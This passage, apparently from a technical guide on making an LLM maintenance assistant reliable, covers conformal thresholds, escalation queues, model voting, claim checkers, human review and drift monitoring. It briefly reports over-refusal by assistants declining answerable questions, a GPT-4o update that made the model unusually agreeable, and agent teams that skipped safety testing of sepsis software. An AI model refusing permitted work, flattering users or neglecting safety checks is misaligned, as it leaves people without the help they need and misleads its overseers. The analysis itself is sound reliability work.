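2. For each possible threshold, count the questions that the assistant would both answer and get wrong. Call this number *k*. Raising the threshold can only reduce *k* or leave it unchanged, which the method requires.
3. Add 1 to *k*, to allow for the possibility that the next question also gets a wrong answer, and divide by 1,001.
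4. Choose the lowest threshold for which the result is at most 2%.

The condition is

(k + 1) / 1,001 ≤ 0.02, so k ≤ 19.02

At most 19 questions may be both answered and wrong. In the table above, the assistant reaches this limit by escalating 50 questions.

The proof treats the next question as one of a group of 1,001. If it comes from the same source as the other 1,000, it is equally likely to be any member of the group. A threshold that allows wrong answers to at most 2% of the group therefore has at most a 2% chance of allowing a wrong answer to the next question. The engineer doesn't know whether the next answer will be wrong, but assuming it will be can only make the threshold stricter.

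This guarantee holds on average, over new questions like those in the calibration set and over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. The true rate will be above 2% for nearly half of those sets and above 2.8% for about one in 20. An organisation that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold should allow 12 wrong answers instead of 19.

The guarantee also does not cover the error rate among answered questions. An assistant that answered only 100 of the 1,000 questions would pass even if it got 19 of those 100 wrong.

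The guarantee also doesn't apply to each group of questions separately. Ten of the 30 errors come from the 50 questions without an answer in the corpus. If all ten were among the 19 errors that remained, the assistant would still get a fifth of those 50 questions wrong. An engineer can set separate thresholds for groups that the software can recognise in advance, such as aircraft types, but each group needs its own calibration questions. With a 2% limit and fewer than 49 questions, no threshold satisfies the condition, so the assistant would have to escalate everything in that group. The 0.1% limit on serious failures requires at least 999 questions, and with exactly 999, none of the answers shown can be a serious failure.

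The guarantee no longer holds if the questions change. In the workshop with more comparisons and unanswerable questions, the assistant fails on 5.1% of questions. If the old threshold still caught 11 of every 30 errors, about 3.2% of questions would get a wrong answer.

### Removing doubtful claims

Once the software scores each claim in a long answer, it can delete those below a threshold and show the rest. To set the threshold, an engineer marks every claim in, say, 200 answers as true or false. An answer fails if it still contains a false claim after the deletions. For a limit of 10%, the threshold must satisfy (k + 1)/201 ≤ 0.10, where k is the number of failed answers, so at most 19 of the 200 may fail. The guarantee again holds only on average over similar questions.

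The amount of content lost depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. With 12 claims per procedure and the 99% accuracy per claim assumed earlier, about 11% of procedures contain a false claim if errors are independent. To reduce this to 2%, the software must remove about five-sixths of the false claims. If the claim scores worked as well as the score in the table above, the software would have to delete about 29% of all claims, or three to four per procedure, and most of these would be true.

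A gap like that may be harmless in a summary of a pump's service history but dangerous in a procedure. If the software deletes "release hydraulic pressure" because the samples were inconsistent about that step, the answer can still count as a success under the guarantee, even though following it could injure the technician. An empty answer would also count as a success. For procedures, the software should use the scores to mark doubtful steps or to escalate the whole answer.

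A new kind of question can weaken claim filtering. False claims may become more common, and the scores may separate them less well from true ones, as happened when Tan and colleagues moved their probes from one subject to another. The engineer would then have to mark new answers claim by claim, which takes longer than marking each answer once.

### How thresholds fail in use

A threshold can cause over-refusal, in which the assistant declines questions it could have answered correctly. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, the CustomGPT.ai product declined about 96 of the 982 questions that its documents could answer. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were refusals even though the retrieved text contained the answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found, in a small test of 50 items, that two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, declined 10% of answerable items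 when instructed to abstain without enough evidence.

Needless refusals can also undermine safety. A technician who often gets no answer may stop asking and work from memory, and any resulting mistakes won't appear in the assistant's error rate. The organisation therefore needs to sample declined questions as well as answered ones, and count how many of the declined ones the assistant would have got right.

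Escalation can also overload the experts. If each escalated question takes ten minutes, 150 a day take 25 hours, more than three engineers can work in eight-hour days. With two engineers, about 50 questions a day would go unanswered. Delays become long even before there is more work than the staff can handle. In a simple queueing model with one engineer, random arrivals and an average of ten minutes per question, the average time to a reply is 50 minutes when the engineer is busy 80% of the time and 200 minutes at 95%. Pan and colleagues count late escalation as a failure in its own right.

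If delays raise the cost of an escalation from 10 to 40, the formula lowers the threshold from 95% to 80%. The organisation can then hire more engineers or accept more wrong answers, but it should make that choice openly. It can also rank the queue by expected harm, so a doubtful torque value comes before a doubtful paint code.

Some technicians will reword a declined question until they get an answer. In the example, escalating 150 questions stops two-thirds of wrong answers. If the scores for different wordings were independent, a wrong answer would get through 1 − (2/3)³ = 70% of the time when a technician tried three wordings, instead of 33%. The scores will be related, so the true figure is probably between the two. The conformal guarantee does not cover these attempts, because the calibration set contained no rewordings of declined questions. The software can reduce the problem by treating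 a reworded question as the same question and keeping it escalated until an engineer replies.

Finally, a threshold set for one model can remain in place after that model is replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when asked factual questions without access to sources. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same. An organisation that compared only the net scores could conclude that nothing important had changed.

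The scores can shift too. Suppose 50 of the old model's 1,000 answers scored below 0.80, including 11 errors, and the new model gives every answer a higher score, leaving only ten below 0.80. The software would escalate fewer questions, and the engineers might welcome the lighter queue without knowing that more errors were reaching technicians. The engineer can reuse the calibration questions if nobody has tuned the system on them, but someone has to mark the new model's answers. Marking 1,000 answers at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, and the organisation should finish before the new model replaces the old one.

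## Adding checks: voting, verification and human review

In the example above, escalating the 150 most doubtful questions still leaves ten wrong answers a day. To catch more of them, the organisation can have several models answer each question, use software to compare each answer with its sources, or ask a person to read it before the technician does. All of these checks make mistakes, and a check helps least when it fails on the answers the assistant got wrong.

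### Redundancy and common causes

Suppose three assistants answer every question, and the software shows the answer that at least two of them give. Each assistant is wrong 3% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that two or more are wrong is

3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.0026

Voting would then cut the wrong answers from 30 a day to fewer than three. The number would be even lower because two wrong assistants outvote the third only if they give the same answer.

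Now suppose that half of each assistant's failures have a shared cause, such as a scrambled torque table in a manual that all three read. All three then fail together on 1.5% of questions. On the other 98.5%, each assistant fails independently about 1.5% of the time, which produces a wrong majority on another 0.07% of questions. The total is about 1.6%, or 16 wrong answers a day. A larger panel could remove most of the 0.07%, but not the 1.5%, because the failures behind it are *common-cause failures*.

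Software engineers have tried the same idea with programs. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write a program from one specification, all the versions run, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

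Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent errors would produce, and eight failed together on two tests. Several students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. Students at both universities made shared mistakes, so a common teacher does not explain them.

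Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may improve reliability less than the independence formula predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

A recent repeat supports them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI agents, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The programs came from several companies' models and used three programming languages, but many contained the same error. They calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest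 circle containing them.

Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, close to the average for a single faulty program when the worst one is excluded. Voting therefore tended to remove nearly all the failures or hardly any, depending on whether two programs in the group shared a fault.

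### Stopping when two answers disagree

Redundant systems can switch to a fallback when their outputs disagree, instead of voting. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls, in which two programs run on different processors. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew relies on backup procedures. Swedish railways used a similar design that turned the signals red when two programs disagreed.

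The maintenance assistant could likewise escalate a question whenever two models give different answers. The table compares this with voting, for 1,000 questions a day. The figures are for the worst case, in which models that get the same question wrong always give the same wrong answer.

| Design | Wrong answers shown if errors are independent | Wrong answers shown if half are shared | Questions escalated |
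|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Three assistants, majority vote | 2.6 | 15.7 | Almost none |
| Two assistants, escalate if they disagree | 0.9 | 15.2 | 58 if independent, 30 if half are shared |

Comparing two assistants lets through slightly fewer errors than a vote among three and uses one fewer model, but it gives the engineers more work. Either design catches few of the errors that the assistants share.

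### Errors that language models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the most accurate models shared many errors even when different companies had built them. If an organisation replaces its second model with a better one, the new model will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes that the first model also makes.

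*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on Colombian law. A majority vote answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a popular wrong option. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

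*Hidden Clones* (2026) gives a standard formula for how many independent votes *n* correlated votes are worth:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two voters' errors. The divisor is the design effect described earlier for clustered questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated rough quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

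The correlation between each pair of assistants' errors is not enough to predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Suppose each of three assistants gets 30 of 1,000 questions wrong, and any two of them share ten of those errors. If all three share the same ten, the majority is wrong ten times. If each pair shares a different ten, the majority is wrong 30 times, which is no better than one assistant, even though the correlation between each pair is the same as in the first case.

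Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a related result about the rate at which all the models are wrong together. Neither a vote nor a *router*, a program that picks one model for each question, can have an error rate below this, because when every model is wrong there is no right answer to choose. Chen shows that pairwise correlations are not enough to determine the rate. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). This was more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted, although 17 problems are too few for a precise comparison. In theory, routers could have done better than always using the best model, but the ones Chen tested hardly improved on it.

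Mixing models can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a study by Nogueira and colleagues of generated code, in which the improvement was less than half of what would be expected if the models' errors were independent, and depended mainly on which models were combined. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, used 174,384 votes by 28 models to predict how well committees would do on new cases. Allowing for correlated errors raised R², a measure of how closely the predictions matched the results, from 0.840 to 0.967. An organisation can avoid much of this modelling by running the candidate models on its own marked questions and comparing how many errors the vote and the best single model make.

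A second model adds little protection if it reads the same outdated page as the first. It is more useful if it uses a different source, such as the parts database instead of the scanned manuals.

### Voting over very small steps

Voting works much better when each question is easy to answer correctly and the errors are scattered. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system made a fresh call to the model for every move and gave it only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. It sampled answers for each move until one was *k* votes ahead of every other.

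If a single sample is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right move wins is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, it would make about 1,000 errors over the puzzle's roughly one million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes gives the system a 35% chance of finishing without an error, and requiring a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and the system made every move correctly.

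Several features of the task made this possible. The researchers had supplied a correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each move was so simple that the model was far more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, and software could count votes by exact match. Errors also rarely coincided. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. They discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came when the model had become confused. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

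Voting makes things worse when the wrong answer is the more likely one, as it is when the model reads revision C. At p = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time if a lead of three votes is required, and only 2% if a lead of ten is required. For the maintenance assistant, voting is better suited to long, simple jobs in which mistakes are random slips, such as copying 200 part numbers from a page into a table.

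### Checking claims against their sources

Software can check an answer against the documents instead of producing a second answer. It first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. For example, "They take 45 newton metres" has to become "The mounting bolts of the P-40 pump take 45 newton metres", or the software might accept a passage about other bolts. It then finds the relevant passage for each claim, usually by following the citation. Finally, a model classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not mentioning it.

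A source can be relevant to a claim without supporting it, so relevance and support need separate judgements. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, which cites a textbook page defining Taylor series as infinite sums. The page is relevant but contradicts the claim. They tested eight models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many of which they had deliberately corrupted. On factual support, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close for the test to distinguish between them, although the most expensive judge cost about 50 times as much as the cheapest.

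The most widely used benchmark for this task, LLM-AggreFact, contains 29,320 test claims that people have labelled supported or unsupported. It ranks checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims they pass and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.5% for a system that combines three models, which matches the best published checker. Their system passes 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but have released its verdict on every claim so others can check the score.

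Checkers' accuracy varies widely with the material. On one set of expert questions, all the leading checkers score about 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Summaries of long news articles are also difficult. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries of these articles, while one of its component models caught only 21 when used alone. Most of the summaries that only the full system caught were largely right but had one wrong detail, such as a time or a quantity, much as a maintenance procedure might have one wrong torque value.

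Checkers with similar scores can also make different mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a specialised model that costs about 1/187 as much. Their balanced accuracies on 495 claims were within a point of each other, but Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra passed 14.1%. An organisation that looked only at balanced accuracy would probably choose Jev because it is cheaper, without knowing that it passed more unsupported claims.

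### What a checker does to 1,000 answers

Suppose a checker catches 70% of the assistant's 30 wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the 970 right ones. It catches 21 errors, misses nine and raises about 49 false alarms, so only 30% of the answers it flags are wrong. The table compares this with two sets of rates from GauntletScore's benchmark results. Those rates are for single claims, not whole answers, so the last two rows are only a rough guide.

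| Errors caught and right answers flagged | Errors caught | Errors left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 5% | 21 | 9 | 49 |
| 77.2% and 18.1% (average over the benchmark) | 23 | 7 | 176 |
| 90.8% and 15.1% (its set of RAG answers) | 27 | 3 | 146 |

False alarms waste time, and Hobbs and Hinson point out that they also lead people to ignore the checker. Longer answers are more likely to trigger them. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 46% of correct procedures with 12 claims. Models also differ greatly in how often they raise false alarms. *FinVerBench* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, found all 62 errors inserted into financial statements and flagged none of the 43 clean ones. Four other models flagged between 21% and 84% of the clean statements.

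A checker can also reward vagueness. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), a small model wrote about structured data with and without a detailed set of evidence. Without the evidence, it named fewer things and gave fewer numbers, so a larger share of its claims passed the checks (26.1% against 19.7%). But each text contained fewer verified claims on average (1.29 against 1.60). An engineer should therefore measure both the number of useful claims that pass and the share that pass. Otherwise, the assistant may improve its score by giving vague answers, such as "tighten the bolts to the specified torque" without stating the torque.

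The largest gap in a claim checker is that it lets superseded procedures through, as described earlier. These caused eight failures a day in the fault tree. If those eight are among the 30 errors, a checker that catches 70% of unsupported answers catches about 15 of the other 22 and leaves about 15 errors in total. Catching the eight caused by superseded procedures requires a check on the document itself.

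### Deterministic checks

Ordinary software can check some properties of an answer by a fixed rule, so the same input always gives the same result. The table lists checks that suit the maintenance assistant.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the cited revision in the document office's register | The document is in force | Whether it covers the pump under repair |
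| Open the cited page and search for the quoted words | The page exists and contains them | Whether they support the claim |
| Check and convert units | "45" is a torque in newton metres | Whether 45 is the right number |
| Repeat the arithmetic | The sum is correct | Whether the model added the right figures |
| Fetch the value from the parts database | The answer matches the approved record | Whether the record is right |
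| Test the answer against formal rules | It breaks none of them | Whether the rules are complete and correct |

Each check catches only some kinds of error. In the benchmark by Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 98.4% of the links opened, but only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. The gap is far larger than in ordinary use because the researchers deliberately made most of the citations bad, but it shows that whether a link opens is a poor test of whether the source supports the claim.

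The checks can also raise false alarms, because somebody has to turn a requirement into an exact rule. Hobbs and Hinson included a rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source. It caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. A rule for torques would make similar mistakes if it did not recognise that 45 newton metres and 33.2 pound-feet are the same value. Unlike a model's misjudgement, this fault is easy to reproduce, and an engineer can correct it permanently.

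Formal rules can cover more complicated requirements. Brooker describes an Amazon service in which a language model extracts rules from a set of documents and facts from an answer. A *solver*, a program that works through logical conditions exactly, then tests whether the facts are consistent with the rules. If the manual requires a technician to release the pressure before loosening any fitting on a pressurised line, the solver could reject a procedure that reverses those steps. But the model may have extracted the wrong rule, so someone who knows the equipment should approve the rules before the assistant uses them.

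These checks complement a language model well because they cost little and fail for different reasons. If the lookup in the document register catches all eight superseded procedures and the claim checker catches 15 of the other 22 errors, about seven of the 30 are left. A second claim checker would not have helped with the superseded procedures.

When the technician just needs a torque value, the organisation can have the software display it directly from the database and use the model only to identify which pump and bolts the technician means. The model can still identify the wrong pump, so the display should name the pump and bolts as well as the torque.

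### People miss errors too

Many organisations rely on human reviewers to catch the software's errors, but reviewers also have a failure rate, and it may rise when they are checking a machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly, even when better evidence is available. Pan and colleagues list it among the human and organisational conditions that influence technical failures. As mentioned earlier, people are especially likely to overlook a model's wrong answers on difficult questions, where a reviewer would be most useful.

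Court filings show that professional duty and the threat of punishment do not make people check AI output reliably. Hobbs and Hinson cite a database kept by Damien Charlotin, which by November 2026 listed 2,292 cases involving invented or suspect AI content in more than 40 countries. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of nine citations that a law firm's AI tool produced were fictitious, and a US federal court sanctioned three attorneys. A California appeals court fined another attorney $5,000 for citing a single case that did not exist. Like Full Fact's collection of reported mistakes, the database cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

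Pan and colleagues describe a similar case in consulting. A report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court. The errors appear to have come from AI. Whatever review the report went through did not catch them, although looking up each reference would have exposed the missing works.

Fluent writing may be part of the explanation. Hobbs and Hinson argue that well-organised text used to be a sign that someone had done the work, and that models now produce it without the work. In an example from their own company, an AI-drafted message credited an attorney with winning a court decision he had only written about. The sentence read naturally, and the company sent the message unchecked.

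In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Listing what to verify is better than asking for a "review", which a busy lawyer can satisfy by reading the text through. Software could check whether each case exists with a database lookup, leaving the lawyer more time to check whether the case supports the argument.

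### Comparing ways to review

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in general may catch fewer of those that get past the software checks, because the remaining errors are likely to be more convincing. If nine errors remain and the reviewer catches 80% of them, about two reach the technicians. At 50%, four or five do. An engineer therefore has to measure the reviewer's catch rate on answers that have already passed the other checks.

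One way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant known errors in the review queue and remove them before they can reach a technician. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 67% and 89%. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots a torque of 4,500 newton metres where the correct value is 45 may still miss 54.

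The table compares several ways to organise the review of 1,000 answers with 30 errors. The catch rates are invented. The 70 flagged answers come from the checker that catches 70% of errors, and an ordinary review takes five minutes per answer.

| Design | Catch rate | Hours a day | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every answer attentively | 80% | 83 | 6 |
| Read every answer, with attention fading | 50% | 83 | 15 |
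| Read only the flagged answers | 80% | 6 | 13 |
| Look up flagged answers before seeing what the assistant wrote | 95% | 12 | 10 |
| Read a random 50 answers | 80% | 4 | 29 |

Having reviewers read every answer is the best design only if they stay attentive, which is hard when 97% of the answers are right. If their catch rate drops to 50%, they leave more errors than a reviewer who reads only the flagged answers, which takes a fraction of the time. The random sample catches almost no errors but is worth keeping because it is the only design in the last three rows that can reveal what the checker misses.

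A reviewer who looks up the answer before seeing the assistant's cannot defer to it, which protects against automation bias. This takes twice as long here and works better for values than for long procedures, which two people may correctly write in different ways. The reviewer should also use the controlled manual rather than the assistant's search tool. Otherwise the reviewer and the assistant may both find revision C, and their agreement will not show that the answer is correct. Where an error could injure someone, the organisation can require this review even when the checker has not flagged the answer.

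### Responsibility for the whole answer

Adding reviewers can also make each one feel less responsible. If a second engineer will check the answer, the first may read it less carefully, and the second may assume the first has already looked up the torque. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and it also occurs in teams of AI agents.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that used the same model, with one as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, they had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No design could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

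With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent Claude models and 5 points or less with two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap.

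In the sepsis runs, agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less on the recommender task, so diffusion of responsibility is probably not the only cause.

Srinivasan and colleagues found several obvious remedies unreliable. They had agents review each other's work, told reviewers to look for safety problems, and set up a group chat. On the sepsis task, even telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one agent became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The study tested only Claude models, and its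 tasks forced a choice between safety and cost that a technician's question usually does not. But a maintenance assistant could easily have the same weakness if one agent searches, another writes and a third checks citations. All three could do their jobs correctly while the answer omits a warning to release pressure, because none is responsible for comparing the finished procedure with the manual. One agent or person should make that comparison, with access to the original document and the authority to stop the answer.

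## Keeping the system reliable in operation

Suppose the maintenance assistant passes its acceptance test by answering 2,995 questions without a serious failure. The result applies only to the configuration and the mix of questions that the engineer tested. Both can change once the assistant is in use, sometimes without anyone in the organisation knowing.

### Why test evidence expires

Zhao separates changes in the service, in how people use it and in how the organisation judges its answers, because each undermines a different part of the evidence. A new model can alter every answer. A shift towards harder questions raises the overall failure rate even if the assistant is unchanged. If the organisation replaces its LLM judge, the measured failure rate may change even if the answers don't.

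A supplier that hosts the model can also change it, or the software around it, without notice. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, calls this *version drift*, as opposed to *data drift*, in which the inputs change but the model stays the same.

### Hosted models that changed

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). In April 2025, GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update, which OpenAI withdrew within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) that the model kept the same name throughout, so users could not tell which version they had. From 5 August to 4 September that year, a bug worsened a small percentage of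 Claude Sonnet 4's answers, according to an Anthropic statement that Willison (2025) quotes.

In 2026 even Anthropic had trouble finding out why the quality of its programming assistant, Claude Code, had declined. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the three changes responsible, made in March and April. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The third was a prompt that limited the length of replies. Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general decline. The new prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests, run after users complained, included one that showed a 3% drop. Customers who called the models directly were unaffected, so nobody could have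 found the cause from a log of model names alone.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how common unannounced changes are. They sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each set of 24 readings with the next and flagged only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a service has about a 58% chance of at least one suspected change in a year. All but three involved open-weight models, and an organisation can avoid such changes by downloading the model and running it itself.

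The researchers found no changes in OpenAI's own service. Ristea and Mavroudis, however, sent 69,600 identical requests to six OpenAI model names in spring 2026 and received between 37 and 223 different configuration codes for each name, including names with a fixed date. The two results are compatible, because a code may change with the servers while the answers stay the same. A dated name is still worth using, but it does not guarantee that the service is the one the engineer tested.

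### Which change needs which test

The organisation can decide in advance what to retest after each kind of change.

| Change | What it can invalidate | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model or its settings | Failure rates, confidence scores, thresholds and the catch rates of checks | Full acceptance test, with new calibration |
| Prompt | Any answer, including kinds the edit was not meant to affect | Old test questions and a fresh sample of every kind; full test if the results shift |
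| Chunking, index or re-ranker | Retrieval, and confidence scores that depend on the passages | Whether the right pages come back, then a marked sample and new calibration |
| One revised document | Answers about that equipment | Automatic check that the new values appear and the old revision is gone |
| Manuals for a new aircraft type | Failure rate and calibration for that type | About 100 marked answers before technicians see confidence figures |
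| Users or their questions | The weights, and any kind of question the test left out | New weights, and tests of the new kinds |
| Judge or marking rules | Comparison with earlier results | Old answers marked both ways; no need to rerun the assistant |

*AI Assurance* (2026) warns that changing the model and the prompt at once carries the highest risk, and recommends isolating each change first. Because a full acceptance test takes about 250 hours of marking, a reasonable compromise is to try the new model with the old prompt on a small set of questions, then add the new prompt, and run the full test only on the final combination.

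For the smaller tests, *RADE* (2026) recommends one set of questions that stays the same and another that is new each time. It also proposes a simple measure of how much an update changed:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here *g* is the type of outcome for a question *x*, such as answering, declining or escalating. If 30 of 500 questions get a different type of outcome after an update, *D* is 6%, and an engineer can read those 30 to see whether the changes are improvements. But if the system's answer for the P-40 pump's torque changes from 45 to 54 newton metres, *D* stays the same because both outcomes are answers, so the engineer also has to compare the answers' values.

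### Monitoring and the error budget

Tests before release cannot reveal changes that a supplier makes afterwards. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full test campaigns. For the maintenance assistant, the 0.1% target allows 30 serious failures in a month of 30,000 questions, an allowance engineers call an *error budget*. A team that has used up its budget typically postpones optional changes to work on reliability.

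Nobody knows the true number of failures, so a technician marks 100 random answers a day, which takes about eight hours. A month's sample should contain about three serious failures if the assistant is on target, and 15 if the rate has risen to 0.5%. Each failure in the sample represents about ten in use, but three in a month are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 6 to 88 a month. Nine in three months narrow the range to between 14 and 57 a month. The sample is therefore large enough to detect far more failures than the 30 allowed each month, but too small to show whether the assistant had 25 or 35.

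### What each signal misses

Random samples work best alongside other signals, because each has different gaps.

| Signal | Best at detecting | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | A large, lasting rise in the failure rate | Brief faults and small rises |
| Sentinel questions, a fixed set with known answers | A change in one of those answers, within a day | Faults outside the set, and changes in what technicians ask |
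| User complaints | Problems nobody thought to test for | Errors that users do not notice |
| Automatic drift signals | Sudden changes across many answers | Wrong answers that resemble right ones |

If a bad index build causes five serious failures in one day, there is a 59% chance that none of them is among the 100 answers the technician marks. Sentinel questions might reveal the fault that night if one of them depends on the damaged part of the index. Someone also has to update the expected answers whenever a manual changes, or a correct new torque value will be flagged as an error.

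An unchanged model can also give different answers to the same sentinel questions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% of repeats in one case and 7.0% in another. At those rates, 200 sentinels would produce about 6 to 14 different answers a night. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the supplier had silently changed something. A single failure could just as easily be chance, so an engineer should run the sentinels several times before concluding that the supplier changed something.

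Complaints are even harder to interpret. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) describes a poll of technology readers in which more than 60% of over 1,200 voters said Google's Gemini had got worse. The voters chose to take part and nobody checked Gemini's answers, so the poll is a reason to investigate but does not measure a failure rate. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the Claude Code complaints from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. It says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible. The maintenance assistant should therefore have a report button that saves the question, the answer and the sources.

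The automatic signals listed in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), such as the length of answers and their similarity to earlier ones, would barely change if the assistant started giving 54 newton metres instead of 45. The method that Chauvin and colleagues used is much more sensitive to changes in the model and would cost about 14 US cents a year for one service at GPT-4.1's prices. But it cannot show what changed or whether the answers got worse, and only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace provided the necessary probabilities. It works best as a trigger for running the sentinels and marking extra answers.

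### False alarms and late detection

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats monitoring as a test of the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other unless the organisation collects more data.

Suppose the engineer raises an alarm when a month's sample contains seven or more serious failures. An assistant whose serious failure rate is exactly on target would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months, and one with a rate of 0.5% would trigger the alarm in 99% of months. But the engineer has to wait until the end of the month for the result. To check every day without adding false alarms, the engineer needs a sequential test, like those mentioned earlier for acceptance testing.

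A common choice is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. A serious failure is five times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 0.1%, so each one adds ln 5, or 1.61, to a running score. Each answer without a serious failure subtracts ln(0.999/0.995), or about 0.4 per 100 answers. Rescaled to round numbers, the score loses one point a day and gains four for each failure, but never falls below zero. The table shows the average results for two alarm limits.

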